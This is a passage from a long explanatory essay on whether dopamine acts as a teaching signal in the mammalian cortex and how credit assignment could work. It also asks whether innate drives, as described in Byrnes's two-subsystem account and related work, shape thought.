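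The share also rose when water came at random times, so the mice didn't need to learn a task. Henschke and colleagues suggest a permissive mechanism, in which reward allows V1 to enhance whatever the mouse is seeing. But a teaching signal could have the same effect, because unpredictable water produces a positive prediction error each time, and the recently active synapses would mostly be those that respond to the grating.

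These results conflict with Zhong's less than they seem to, because Henschke's group recorded only V1, where Zhong's group found little change in the number of selective neurons with or without reward. V1 already has many neurons tuned to gratings, so exposure may add little there, while other visual areas have more to learn from natural textures. The studies still disagree about V1 in rewarded mice, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that differences in the tasks or measurements might be responsible.

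*Mouse visual cortex areas represent perceptual and semantic features* reports that after mice learned to sort gratings into two categories, neurons in every visual area had changed their tuning. Neurons in the area POR distinguished the categories better than their responses to the angle and width of the stripes could explain. The experimenters choose the boundary between the categories, so a mouse would have trouble finding it just by looking at the gratings. Feedback about the mouse's choices must have influenced POR somehow, although neurons there tended to reflect those choices even before the mouse learned the categories.

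*Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* reports that monkeys trained to discriminate objects had more selective neurons in that area than untrained monkeys. The changes resembled those in an artificial network that adjusts each connection to improve its performance on the task. But the untrained monkeys had not done the task, so exposure to the objects may account for part of the difference. The network also receives far more detailed feedback than a single dopamine signal could provide.

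Reward might also change how neurons work together without changing how many are selective. A 2026 reanalysis of Zhong's recordings, *How reward and experience shape neural population dynamics in mouse visual cortex*, broke each population's activity down into a few shared patterns. After learning, an average of 3.0 patterns described the activity well in rewarded mice, compared with 4.2 in unrewarded mice. The two main patterns distinguished the corridors better in rewarded mice, where they accounted for 90% of the explained variation, compared with 79% in unrewarded mice. Reward seems to have made the difference between the corridors more prominent in the higher visual areas, while the number of patterns in V1 stayed about the same.

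However, the reanalysis used only three mice per group, and its main statistical tests seem to count each mouse twice, once for the entrance to the corridor and once for the sound. With one value per mouse, that type of test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.1, however large the difference. The rewarded mice were also thirsty, and may have been more alert or moved their whiskers more as they waited for water.

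### Could dopamine be involved anyway?

Withholding water doesn't prevent the release of dopamine. Dopamine in the rodent cortex also rises with movement and with unpleasant events, and many dopamine neurons respond to new things. The unrewarded mice may also have found running rewarding, since Zhong's group had taken the running wheels out of their cages to motivate them to run during the experiment. If so, running was equally rewarding in every corridor and couldn't have taught the cortex to separate the pictures, but it could have released dopamine that permitted the change.

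Zhong's medial region includes part of the retrosplenial cortex and the visual areas beside it. Berger and colleagues found dopamine fibres in roughly corresponding places in rats, so dopamine could act there. The striatal recordings in rats that learned about neutral cues also suggest that dopamine can signal an error in a prediction that has nothing to do with reward. If such a signal reached the visual cortex, dopamine could help to teach it even when no reward was available.

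Other messengers might permit this learning instead of dopamine. Gavornik and Bear prevented mice from learning the sequence of gratings by blocking a type of acetylcholine receptor in V1. Researchers could test whether dopamine is also necessary by repeating Zhong's exposure experiment with dopamine receptors blocked in the medial areas, then testing the mice after the drug wears off. If the neurons became selective as usual, dopamine released there would not be necessary for this kind of learning.

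Even that result would be weak evidence about the frontal cortex. Visual areas receive a constant stream of detailed input, and the patterns in it are often enough to tell objects apart. Frontal areas help an animal choose what to do, and the best choice can depend on its needs and on outcomes it couldn't discover just by looking. In rodents, the frontal areas also have many more dopamine fibres than V1. The best evidence for learning without reward therefore comes from a part of the cortex that dopamine was already unlikely to teach directly.

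## Could a broadcast reward signal train the cortex, and what else could?

A three-factor rule only partly solves the credit assignment problem. It limits the change after a reward to recently active synapses, but the cortex is always active, so many of those synapses were active for reasons unrelated to the reward. A network can still learn by trial and error from one shared number, although larger networks take longer. Theorists have proposed several ways to speed this up, most of which need additional signals. Experimenters have also found signals in the cortex that might train it without dopamine.

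### Why one number is a weak teacher

In the simplest kind of trial-and-error learning, every connection in a network changes slightly at random on each trial. If the outcome is better than before, each connection changes further in the same direction, and if it is worse, each connection changes in the opposite direction.

Suppose the reward rises by 1 whenever any connection grows by 1, and each random change ξ is either +1 or −1. The reward then changes by the sum of all the random changes, and the network multiplies each connection's own change by that sum:

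update of connection 1 = ξ₁ × (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ + …) = 1 + noise

The 1 comes from multiplying ξ₁ by itself. It is the signal, and its sign is correct because every connection should grow. The noise comes from the other connections and averages to zero over many trials, but in a network of N connections its typical size on a single trial is about √N. With 10,000 connections, the noise is about 100 times as large as the signal. Averaging over K trials divides the noise by √K.

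One can measure the quality of an update by its alignment with the best direction, which is the cosine of the angle between the two. An alignment of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Here it is roughly

alignment ≈ 1 / √(1 + N/K)

| Connections (N) | 1 trial | 100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
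| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

*Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (Kang, Richards and Sabatini, 2026) derives almost the same formula for random changes with a bell-shaped distribution. In the simulations in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025), the number of steps needed to reach an alignment of 0.95 also grew in proportion to the number of connections. By the formula, reaching that alignment takes about nine trials per connection.

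Animals don't get that many trials. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained mice to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen. The mice that learned needed a median of 3,376 trials to get 70% right. After 3,376 trials, the alignment would be about 0.50 for 10,000 connections and 0.06 for a million. A mouse's cortex has millions of neurons and far more synapses.

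Poor alignment slows learning but doesn't prevent it. In the example, the updates to all the connections add up to the square of the summed random changes, which can't be negative. So if the steps are small, each update moves the network in a direction that is at least slightly right.

Artificial networks usually avoid the problem with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. A single trial then gives the best direction in which to change the connections for that trial, however large the network is. Neuroscientists doubt that the brain does this literally, partly because the error would have to travel back through connections with the same strengths as the forward ones.

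### Making the search smaller

The calculation may be too pessimistic, because a brain could vary the activity of its neurons instead of the strength of every synapse. A layer of 100 neurons with 100 inputs each has 10,000 synapses but only 100 activities to vary. If a neuron happens to fire more than usual and the outcome is good, the learning rule strengthens the synapses from its active inputs. *An Educated Guess* (Hübotter, Thill and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error then depends on the number of neurons, not synapses, although this advantage shrinks when several layers vary at once. *Learning to solve the credit assignment problem* (2019) points out that REINFORCE, a standard rule for learning from reward, is equivalent to this method when the variation follows a bell curve, so the formula applies to it in that case, with N as the number of neurons.

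The search gets smaller still if neurons vary together. Kang and colleagues build on the observation that activity in a large population of neurons mostly varies along a few shared directions. Suppose that 10,000 neurons vary along only 100 directions, and that these capture 80% of the best update (measured by squared length). After 100 trials, varying every neuron independently gives an alignment with the best update of about 0.10, whereas varying them along the shared directions gives about 0.63. In their simulations, using shared directions substantially improved learning on image-recognition tasks, though backpropagation still did better on the largest one. But the networks were given the full error at the output and used random variation only to estimate how each neuron affected it, whereas an animal that gets a drop of water has much less information.

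Another approach is to give parts of the network their own goals. *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022) reports that forward gradient learning scales much better with many local errors, about a quarter of a million in one of the larger networks. Dopamine couldn't provide that many separate errors, but a cortex that predicts its own input might.

Granato and colleagues combine learning from reward with learning from the input. In their simulation of the visual cortex, each connection in an inner layer changes by

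λ × unsupervised change + (1 − λ) × rate × (r − r̄) × (y − p) × x

Here r̄ is the predicted reward, x is the input, and y is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't. The neuron fires with probability p, so y − p is the random part of its activity. For example, suppose a neuron with a 30% chance of firing does fire, and the reward is 0.5 better than predicted. If λ is 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the input is active (x = 1), the connection grows by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.035.

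The network had to respond to 64 images of shapes according to their colour, shape or size. It tended to under-represent the features that mattered for the task when it had too much unsupervised learning, and with too much reward learning it started slowly and then got stuck on poor solutions. The network models a cortex that dopamine teaches directly, since r − r̄ acts on the inner layer. However, 64 simple images don't test whether the method would work at the scale of a brain. The reward also depended on how close each response was to the right one, which is more informative than a drop of water for a correct choice.

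### Marking the connections that mattered

Pieter Roelfsema and his colleagues have developed a different solution since 2005. In their models, a network chooses an action, and the neuron for that action sends feedback to the neurons that helped to activate it. Roelfsema identifies this feedback with attention. It marks synapses according to how much they contributed to the choice, and a shared prediction error then changes only the marked ones:

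change = rate × δ × feedback × input

Suppose one neuron connects to the chosen action with strength 0.8 and another with strength 0.1, and the feedback connections have the same strengths. If the prediction error δ is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the inputs are 1, the synapse onto the first neuron grows by 0.04 and the synapse onto the second by 0.005. If δ is −0.5, they shrink by the same amounts. For simple neurons, this is the change that backpropagation would make to correct the predicted value of the chosen action. The feedback connections must match the forward ones for this to work, and the models achieve this by changing both with the same rule.

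In 2020 Isabella Pozzi, Sander Bohte and Roelfsema reported that networks trained this way classified images as accurately as networks trained by backpropagation, though training took 1 to 3.5 times as long. Their larger image sets were much harder to classify than Granato's shapes. A broadcast signal can therefore train a deep network (one with several layers of adjustable connections) if feedback supplies the detail.

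This is probably the best theoretical case for direct teaching by dopamine, but it requires a signal with the correct sign, and dopamine in the rodent mPFC rises after both unexpected water and unexpected air puffs. The human recordings from the anterior cingulate fit the theory somewhat better, at least when patients didn't have to override a reflex.

### More than one dopamine signal

Dopamine neurons could also send more than one number. In mice steering through a virtual maze, individual dopamine neurons in the VTA responded to different things, such as position, movement or visual cues, but most responded similarly to the reward. One explanation is that each neuron calculates the part of the prediction error that comes from one feature of the situation:

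δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ × (γ × next φᵢ − present φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the activity of feature i, wᵢ is the amount of reward it predicts, and N is the number of features. Suppose a light predicts 0.6 units of reward and a tone predicts 0.3. Both end when a reward of 1 unit comes. The light's error is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the tone's is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. They add up to 0.1, the ordinary prediction error.

This explains why dopamine neurons seem so varied without giving up the standard theory. It doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, because the basic model assumes that the separate signals mix before they reach the synapses, which then receive only the total. A version that kept the signals apart could help, but that would be hard within a single area of the cortex. In the mPFC, for example, fibres that respond more to water and fibres that respond more to shocks run through the same tissue, and dopamine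 lingers there.

Some of the supporting evidence is ambiguous too. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports visual dopamine signals in one part of the striatum that fit the model, but notes that the signals could come from the superior colliculus, an evolutionarily older visual structure, rather than the basal ganglia.

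Cortical neurons may themselves calculate prediction errors for particular features of a stimulus. *Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits* reports that these errors appeared first in the anterior cingulate cortex and later in the prefrontal cortex and striatum. If the timing reflects the direction of influence, the cortex doesn't get these errors from the striatum.

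*Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (Guan, Verch and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm, Artificial Dopamine, in which each layer of a network predicts the value of each possible action and learns from the error in its own prediction. The layers never exchange errors, although higher layers send their activity to lower ones at the next time step. On 14 tasks, including miniature Atari games and simulated movement, the networks often did about as well as ones trained by backpropagation.

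Guan and colleagues based the algorithm on the nucleus accumbens, but a similar arrangement is anatomically possible in the cortex. In rats, mostly separate dopamine neurons supply M1 and the prefrontal cortex, so each area could receive a different signal. But no one has shown that these neurons signal errors in each area's own predictions. The algorithm also changes each connection within a layer according to that connection's effect on the layer's prediction, and a uniform dose of dopamine can't supply this information.

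### Slow training for fast learning

A signal that teaches slowly could still be useful if the cortex then learned quickly without it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 model by Jane Wang and colleagues that works this way. Wang's team trained a network on many versions of a choice task that differed only in how often each option was rewarded. The network's looping connections let its activity carry information from one trial to the next. After training, it could adapt to a new version without further changes to its connections. Its activity kept track of recent choices and rewards, and in effect carried out a faster kind of reinforcement learning.

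Wang's group proposed that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex like this. In 2023 Ryoma Hattori and colleagues found something similar in the orbitofrontal cortex of mice. When they blocked a common form of synaptic plasticity there, mice failed to improve their strategy over many sessions. In expert mice, the same block didn't prevent adaptation to changes in reward within a session, but silencing the area did.

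These results support the idea of slow and fast learning, but they don't show that dopamine does the slow teaching in the cortex. Wang's network learned by backpropagation, so the model assumes that credit assignment is solved. It also treats the prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus as a single network, so dopamine might do all of its teaching in the striatum. If the model is right, an animal that adapts to new rewards while dopamine is blocked in its cortex may be relying on what dopamine taught it earlier.

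### Deep-network signals in the striatum

Liebana and colleagues recorded dopamine only in the striatum, and the deep network in their study's title is a model that explains what they saw. They did not observe dopamine teaching a deep network in the brain, though the title might suggest it.

Thirty of the 40 mice learned the task. Some learned to link both positions of the pattern to the correct turn of a wheel. Others learned only one link. For example, a mouse might turn the wheel right when it saw the pattern on the right, and left otherwise. Both strategies worked about equally well because, except on blank trials, the pattern was always on one side or the other. A mouse's bias in the first days predicted which link it would form weeks later.

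Dopamine in the outer part of the upper striatum depended on each mouse's strategy. In mice that had linked only one of the two patterns to a turn, dopamine rose after that pattern but much less after the other, even on days when they chose equally well for both. A prediction error based on everything the mouse knew should have been similar for the two patterns, since both led to reward equally often. Liebana and colleagues conclude that this dopamine signals an error based only on the visual patterns that the mouse uses.

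They then suppressed dopamine release in this part of the striatum in five mice, at random moments throughout training. Accuracy stayed near 50%, although the mice still developed biases and responded faster over time. In five other mice, which had formed only one link, they stimulated the dopamine fibres there after wrong choices. These mice then made more mistakes with the linked pattern but not with the other one. Water after wrong choices affected all types of trial, so this dopamine signal can't account for all learning from reward.

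The model needed two layers of adjustable connections to reproduce the one-sided strategies, the first representing connections in the cortex and the second representing connections from the cortex to the striatum. It also needed different errors for different pathways to reproduce the effects of stimulation. The first layer learned from the error in the total prediction, but nobody observed that error in the cortex. Liebana and colleagues didn't measure dopamine in the frontal cortex and only speculate that it might carry one of the model's other errors.

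Even if it does, credit assignment remains a problem. The model learns by gradient descent, so how much a cortical connection changes depends on the strength of the next connection, from the cortex to the striatum. Dopamine can't convey that strength to a cortical synapse. Feedback like Roelfsema's could, but it would have to return from the striatum through the rest of the basal ganglia and the thalamus. Liebana and colleagues also acknowledge that other learning rules might explain some of their data. In one candidate, the first layer learns partly from exposure to the images.

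The suppression experiment counts somewhat against direct teaching. The mice presumably still had normal dopamine in the cortex, and they earned water on about half their trials, but they didn't learn to use the patterns over thousands of trials. Cortical dopamine was therefore not enough to teach them this task, unless the cortex had learned something it couldn't express without the striatum.

### Other messengers that respond to reward

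If dopamine doesn't teach the cortex, acetylcholine is a strong candidate in sensory areas, because the neurons that release it send fibres to the whole cortex. In 2015 Balázs Hangya and colleagues reported that these neurons respond to both reward and punishment within about 18 milliseconds, and more strongly when the outcome is less expected. Since the response doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad, it is better suited to marking when the cortex should learn than in which direction it should change.

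In the same year, Marshall Hussain Shuler's group tested whether acetylcholine could replace a reward in V1. They showed animals a flash and, after a fixed delay, used light to activate acetylcholine fibres within V1. The neurons there developed a response to the flash that matched the delay, much as they do when water follows the flash. When the group changed the delay, the activity changed to match. This is close to the local test that researchers would like to see for dopamine, because the group released a messenger in one area of the cortex in place of a reward, and that area learned something new. However, V1 learned when an event would happen, not how good it would be.

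Noradrenaline also seems to signal surprise. In 2023 Rebecca Jordan and Georg Keller recorded noradrenaline fibres in the cortex of mice running through a virtual corridor. The fibres became more active when the scene's movement didn't match the mouse's running, and larger mismatches produced larger responses. The signal was similar in visual and motor areas and did not indicate the direction of the mismatch. Stimulating the fibres for a few minutes helped V1 learn to suppress its response to a visual stimulus during running. Jordan and Keller conclude that noradrenaline adjusts how fast the cortex learns, which would make it a permissive signal. The signal doesn't depend on reward, so it could also have helped the unrewarded mice that learned to distinguish pictures.

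Some evidence suggests that serotonin also changes the speed of learning. In 2018, Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues found that stimulating serotonin neurons made mice learn faster from rewards, but only after a long gap since the previous trial. They stimulated the cell bodies, so the effect could have started outside the cortex.

Noradrenaline and serotonin may together both strengthen and weaken connections in the cortex, which is difficult for a single messenger. In 2015 Kaiwen He and colleagues looked for eligibility traces in slices of visual cortex by pairing activity in the sending and receiving cells and then adding a messenger. Noradrenaline turned one kind of trace into a lasting strengthening, and serotonin turned another kind into a lasting weakening. Both traces lasted a few seconds at most. In 2022 the same laboratory reported that visual responses in living mice grew when noradrenaline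 followed the stimulus and shrank when serotonin did.

With two messengers, the cortex wouldn't need to detect a dip in either. This would avoid one of the main difficulties with dopamine, whose dips are shallow where it is cleared slowly. But for the pair to act as a reward prediction error, noradrenaline would have to dominate after good surprises and serotonin after bad ones. Jordan and Keller's recordings don't suggest such a simple division.

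Inhibitory cells in the cortex also respond to outcomes. In 2022 Zoltán Szadai and colleagues recorded one type, VIP interneurons, in dozens of cortical regions while mice learned to tell sounds apart. Most of these cells became active soon after both rewards and punishments. VIP cells mainly inhibit other inhibitory cells, so their activity reduces the inhibition of nearby excitatory cells and could make plasticity easier. They respond in areas where rodents have few dopamine fibres, but the recordings don't show what activates them or whether the response is necessary for learning.

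### Separate signals for separate neurons

All of these messengers are broadcasts, and they share the scaling problem except where feedback marks the relevant synapses. A signal tailored to each neuron would avoid this problem. According to MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals*, neuroscientists had doubted that brains could send such precise signals.

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, tested the idea by choosing which neurons controlled the reward. They recorded neurons in the retrosplenial cortex of six mice and linked their activity to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group of four or five neurons rotated the pattern towards a target angle that earned a reward, and activity in another group rotated it away. Over two weeks the mice improved, mainly because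 activity in the second group fell.

The researchers compared activity near each cell body with activity far out in the same cell's dendrites, where much of the feedback from other areas arrives. They measured whether each dendritic signal was larger or smaller than expected from the activity near the cell body. Dendritic signals were relatively large in the first group when the pattern was moving towards the target, and in the second group when it was moving away. All six mice showed this difference. The two groups were mixed together in the same tissue, so a broadcast messenger couldn't easily have produced opposite signals in them.

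To test whether learning depends on these signals, Francioni and colleagues activated inhibitory cells in the top layer of the cortex, which suppress the outer dendrites. The difference between the groups disappeared, and the mice learned less well. However, the inhibition also made the neurons less active overall, which might have impaired learning by itself. The dendritic signals were also noisy, and a computer program could use them to distinguish rewarded from unrewarded trials only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signals may also have affected the neurons' activity at that moment without changing any synapses.

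In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues also found that outer dendrites and cell bodies represent cues, actions and corrections differently while animals learn. So this separation isn't limited to the retrosplenial cortex task, but it doesn't by itself make the dendritic activity a teaching signal.

Francioni and colleagues don't know where the tailored signals come from. They list feedback from other cortical areas, local circuits and neuromodulators such as dopamine as possible sources. Dopamine seems unlikely to make the signals differ between neighbouring neurons, but it could still determine how strongly the neurons learn from those signals. The dendritic signals would then play a similar role to Roelfsema's feedback. One could test this by blocking dopamine receptors in the retrosplenial cortex during the task. If the dendritic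 signals remained but the mice stopped learning, dopamine would probably be working alongside them.

The frontal cortex could also send information about reward to sensory areas through ordinary nerve impulses. In 2020 Abhishek Banerjee and colleagues trained mice to respond to one texture but not another, then switched which texture brought the reward. Neurons in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex responded strongly to the switch, and some of them send fibres directly to the primary touch area. When the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal neurons, the mice learned the new rule less well, and neurons in the touch area no longer adjusted their responses to it. Reward could therefore change a sensory area without dopamine acting there and without the basal ganglia first changing what the animal does. The orbitofrontal cortex would still need information about which texture brought the reward,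 and in mice it has only scattered dopamine fibres.

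## Does reward learning tie thought to biological drives?

Whether dopamine teaches the cortex doesn't settle whether people think in order to satisfy innate drives such as hunger, fear and the need for company. Drives can shape thought in at least four ways, most of which don't require dopamine in the cortex. And even if the cortex does learn from dopamine, it could still acquire goals that serve no drive.

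### A cortex that serves the limbic system

A popular version of the claim comes from Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink. In a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described the cortex as a computer that constantly tries to keep a "monkey brain" happy. By "monkey brain" he meant the limbic system, a traditional name for several structures deep in the brain that contribute to emotion, motivation and memory.

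The writer Tim Urban gives the limbic system a similar role in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (2017). He writes that when people do things a dog might also do, such as eating, fighting or running away, "your limbic system is probably behind the wheel". But he describes the relationship more as a struggle than as one between master and servant. He calls the prefrontal cortex "the adult in your head" and describes it watching in horror as the limbic system reaches for a ninth sweet. His "digital tertiary layer" might satisfy both, for example by letting someone enjoy the taste of cake while their body gets a healthy diet.

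Neither picture depends on dopamine, and Urban's description of the limbic system doesn't mention it. A stronger claim is that dopamine trains the cortex to serve the drives. The closest source for that claim is a 2021 blog post by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety.

Urban uses the "triune brain" model of the neurologist Paul MacLean, in which evolution added a limbic system to a reptilian brain and then a cortex on top. Byrnes rejects this anatomy in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026), pointing out that the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers. He names Musk among the people who tell a story like his own but keep the problematic parts of MacLean's.

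Urban describes three parts of the limbic system: the amygdala, the hippocampus and the thalamus. Byrnes groups the amygdala and hippocampus with the cortex, because they also learn from experience, and places the innate drives mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The claim worth testing is therefore that the cortex serves drives that arise in those two regions, rather than in the limbic system Urban describes. This claim doesn't depend on which part of the brain evolved first.

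### Byrnes's first account and its replacement

In the 2021 post *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes proposed that the hypothalamus and brainstem use signals such as pain, sweetness and hunger to calculate how well an animal is doing. In this model, dopamine then carries the prediction error to both the cortex and the striatum, where it changes connections.

His example is a person who walks past an alley and remembers that it has a new ice cream shop. The thought triggers a burst of dopamine. In the cortex, the burst strengthens the link between the sight of the alley and the thought of the shop, so the thought comes to mind more easily next time. In the striatum, the burst strengthens the response to the thought, so the thought is more likely to be selected over competing thoughts once it occurs.

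Byrnes calls these two changes "kinda redundant", and that redundancy makes the example poor evidence for dopamine's role in the cortex. If the striatum keeps the thought of ice cream active for longer, the cortex can strengthen the link between alleys and ice cream by a Hebbian rule, without any dopamine of its own. A person could therefore learn to think of ice cream at every alley with or without dopamine in the cortex.

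The post is weak evidence in any case. In January 2023 Byrnes added a notice that it "has important errors", and he later commented that practically everything he had written in it about neuroanatomy was at least partly wrong. He didn't single out dopamine in the cortex, so his correction isn't evidence against that idea either. He mostly stands by the more abstract arguments, such as why a brain might benefit from more than one reward signal.

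In Byrnes's current account, a learned model of the world, mainly in the cortex, generates thoughts and plans. Other learned circuits estimate what each thought will lead to. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem then rate that outcome as good or bad, given the state of the body. Byrnes calls the innate part the Steering Subsystem and everything that learns the Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume.

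Suppose a hungry person thinks of going out for a sandwich:

1. The cortex produces the thought, drawing on what the person knows about the shop, the route and the taste.
2. The learned predictors estimate its consequences. One might predict salivation and another the overall value of the thought. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* describes a circuit that could predict a meal within the next ten minutes.
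3. The innate circuits combine these estimates with signals of hunger. They can accept the learned estimate of value or override it.
4. If the verdict is good, the thought persists and begins to guide action. If it is bad, another thought takes its place.
5. What happens next trains the predictors, and the cortex improves its model by predicting what the senses will report.

The override in the third step helps explain an experiment that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported in 2013. Rats learned to avoid a lever that appeared just before a squirt of unpleasantly salty water. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies short of salt, which had never happened to them before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it. They hadn't yet tasted salt in their new state, so the drive changed the lever's value without any new outcome to learn from.

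Byrnes also expects only part of the learning system to receive the main reward signal, which fits the uneven supply of dopamine to the cortex. His account could hold even if dopamine did not teach the cortex at all. The innate circuits could still evaluate the cortex's thoughts through the striatum, and those thoughts would still depend on hunger.

### Is there independent support?

In an essay for Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone uses Byrnes's division to explain how an innate drive could respond to something that didn't exist when the drive evolved. He imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The shame comes partly from innate circuits, but those circuits contain no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that predictors he calls Thought Assessors learn which patterns in the cortex tend to precede each innate reaction. There may be hundreds or thousands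 of these predictors, probably in the striatum and similar structures. After enough experience, the right pattern in the cortex can trigger shame, even though the innate circuits have no access to its meaning.

Marblestone discusses dopamine as a prediction error, and his best examples come from songbirds and fruit flies, which have no layered cortex. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which supply different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for associative learning. These examples show that a brain can train different circuits with different dopamine signals. Marblestone doesn't claim that the mammalian cortex learns this way, and the examples don't establish it.

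Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, support the division with counts of cell types. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain huge numbers of neurons but relatively few types. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons and many more types. Chen and Macosko describe the relationship as a power law:

number of types = constant × (number of neurons)ᵏ

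They argue that k is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. For example, doubling the neurons would increase the number of types by about 15% if k is 0.2, but by about 130% if k is 1.2. They interpret this to mean that evolution enlarges a learning system by copying the same units, whereas each new drive or reflex needs its own circuits.

The cell-type counts support a difference between general-purpose and specialised tissue, but they are weaker evidence that the specialised tissue sets the cortex's goals. Chen and Macosko's example of a complicated innate circuit is the swallowing circuit, which has to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. A brainstem full of such reflexes would need many cell types even if it never sent the cortex a reward signal.

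The paper also reviews stimulation experiments, which give more direct support. Activating specific cell groups in rodents can produce thirst, itch, nausea or a state like social isolation. In people, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair and shame. These regions can therefore produce powerful motives, but the experiments don't show how those motives affect what the cortex learns. Dopamine plays only a small part in the argument, as a target of psychiatric drugs and through the loss of dopamine neurons in Parkinson's disease.

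The three accounts aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Marblestone's essay explains Byrnes's ideas. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the concept of the two subsystems and Marblestone for helpful conversations, though their preprint, which hasn't been peer reviewed, does offer new evidence for the idea.

### Four ways a drive can shape thought

A drive could change what the cortex represents. In a fruit-eating animal, for example, more neurons might come to distinguish ripe fruit from unripe than to distinguish two kinds of leaf. Changing these representations is the most obvious role for dopamine in the cortex, and experiments show that removing it from the primary motor cortex (M1) impairs learning there. But acetylcholine or the loop through the striatum might play the same role.

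To find out how much depends on cortical dopamine, researchers could show animals two pictures equally often, give food after only one, and block dopamine receptors in the relevant area in half of the animals. If the dopamine matters, the picture that predicts food should gain more neurons than the other in untreated animals but not in treated ones. If no reward signal reached this area, the two pictures should end up with similar numbers of neurons in every animal. The area could still learn to tell the pictures apart, as the visual cortex of unrewarded mice did, but the number of neurons for each picture would depend on how often it appeared, not on whether it predicted food.

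Drives can also affect which thoughts and actions are selected, without changing what the cortex is able to think. Suppose that 20 of every 100 thoughts that occur to a hungry person are about food. The basal ganglia let these last for two seconds each, while the other 80 last a quarter of a second. The person then spends 40 of every 60 seconds, or two-thirds of the time, thinking about food. The cortex hasn't learned anything from reward in this example. If the basal ganglia let every thought last equally long, the share would fall to 20%.

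This selection of thoughts needs dopamine in the striatum, at least to learn which thoughts to favour, but does not need it in the cortex. Without dopamine in the striatum, a person should come to resemble the patients who lose self-activation after damage to the basal ganglia.

Losing dopamine in the prefrontal cortex would probably make it harder to compare options instead, though each option might still seem as attractive as before. To choose between the gym and a café, a person may have to imagine one, then the other, and remember how appealing the first one seemed. Rats may do something similar. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that when rats paused at a fork in a maze, cells in the hippocampus fired as if the animal were running down one path and then the other. Monkeys with too little prefrontal dopamine have trouble remembering their last choice for even a few seconds,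 so they would probably also be bad at comparing options one after another.

A third influence is on effort. Dopamine is important for keeping a hungry animal working until it gets food. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* quotes a finding that animals without dopamine in the forebrain stop searching for food and eventually starve, but still eat food placed in their mouths. In 1994 John Salamone and colleagues gave rats a choice between a small amount of food and a larger amount behind a barrier. After losing dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, the rats chose the small amount more often. They still chose the larger amount when there was no barrier, so they could tell which was better and still wanted it.

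It is unclear whether effort also requires dopamine in the cortex. Mark Walton and colleagues reported in 2005 that destroying dopamine fibres in the anterior cingulate cortex didn't change how often rats chose to climb for more food. But in 2006 Judith Schweimer and Wolfgang Hauber found that rats chose the easy option more often after a drug blocked D1 receptors there. The drug would also have blocked the effects of any dopamine released by noradrenaline fibres, which might explain the difference. If cortical dopamine matters for effort, an animal without it should still know where the food is and prefer more of it, but give up sooner.

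Finally, drives affect what an animal experiences, and so what it can learn from. A hungry mouse goes where there might be food, and its cortex learns to predict what it sees, hears and smells there. The cortex could do this without any reward signal of its own. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* cites evidence that newborns' brainstems direct their attention to faces and speech. Byrnes thinks curiosity alone might not be enough, because a curious learner could spend its life finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds.

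What an animal looks at early in life can greatly affect its cortex. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces didn't develop the patches of visual cortex that normally specialise in faces. It is less certain that an innate drive makes young monkeys look at faces. The monkeys in this study looked more at hands than at faces once they could see both, but Yoichi Sugita had reported in 2008 that monkeys raised without seeing faces preferred pictures of faces to those of objects.

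An innate tendency to look at faces wouldn't need dopamine in the visual cortex, because midbrain circuits can direct the eyes. To remove the influence of drives on experience, an experimenter would have to control what the animal sees, regardless of where it tries to look. Its cortex would then learn the patterns in what the experimenter showed it, though its drives could still determine how it used what it had learned.

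### Would sparse dopamine set thought free?

A representation can serve a drive even if no drive helped to form it. Zhong's mice seemed to learn where to find water slightly faster if they had already seen the pictures without reward. If so, they were using knowledge from unrewarded experience to satisfy their thirst. Similarly, a person might learn the layout of a town on a walk and use it the next day to find lunch.

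The sparse supply of dopamine to the cortex is therefore weak evidence about how much biological drives influence thought. Even if dopamine never changed a cortical synapse, hunger could still affect which thoughts persist, how hard a person works to act on them and where that person goes. The mice that had dopamine restored only to the upper striatum still ate, so a poor supply to the cortex doesn't seem to have made them indifferent to food.

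### Would teaching show that every goal serves a drive?

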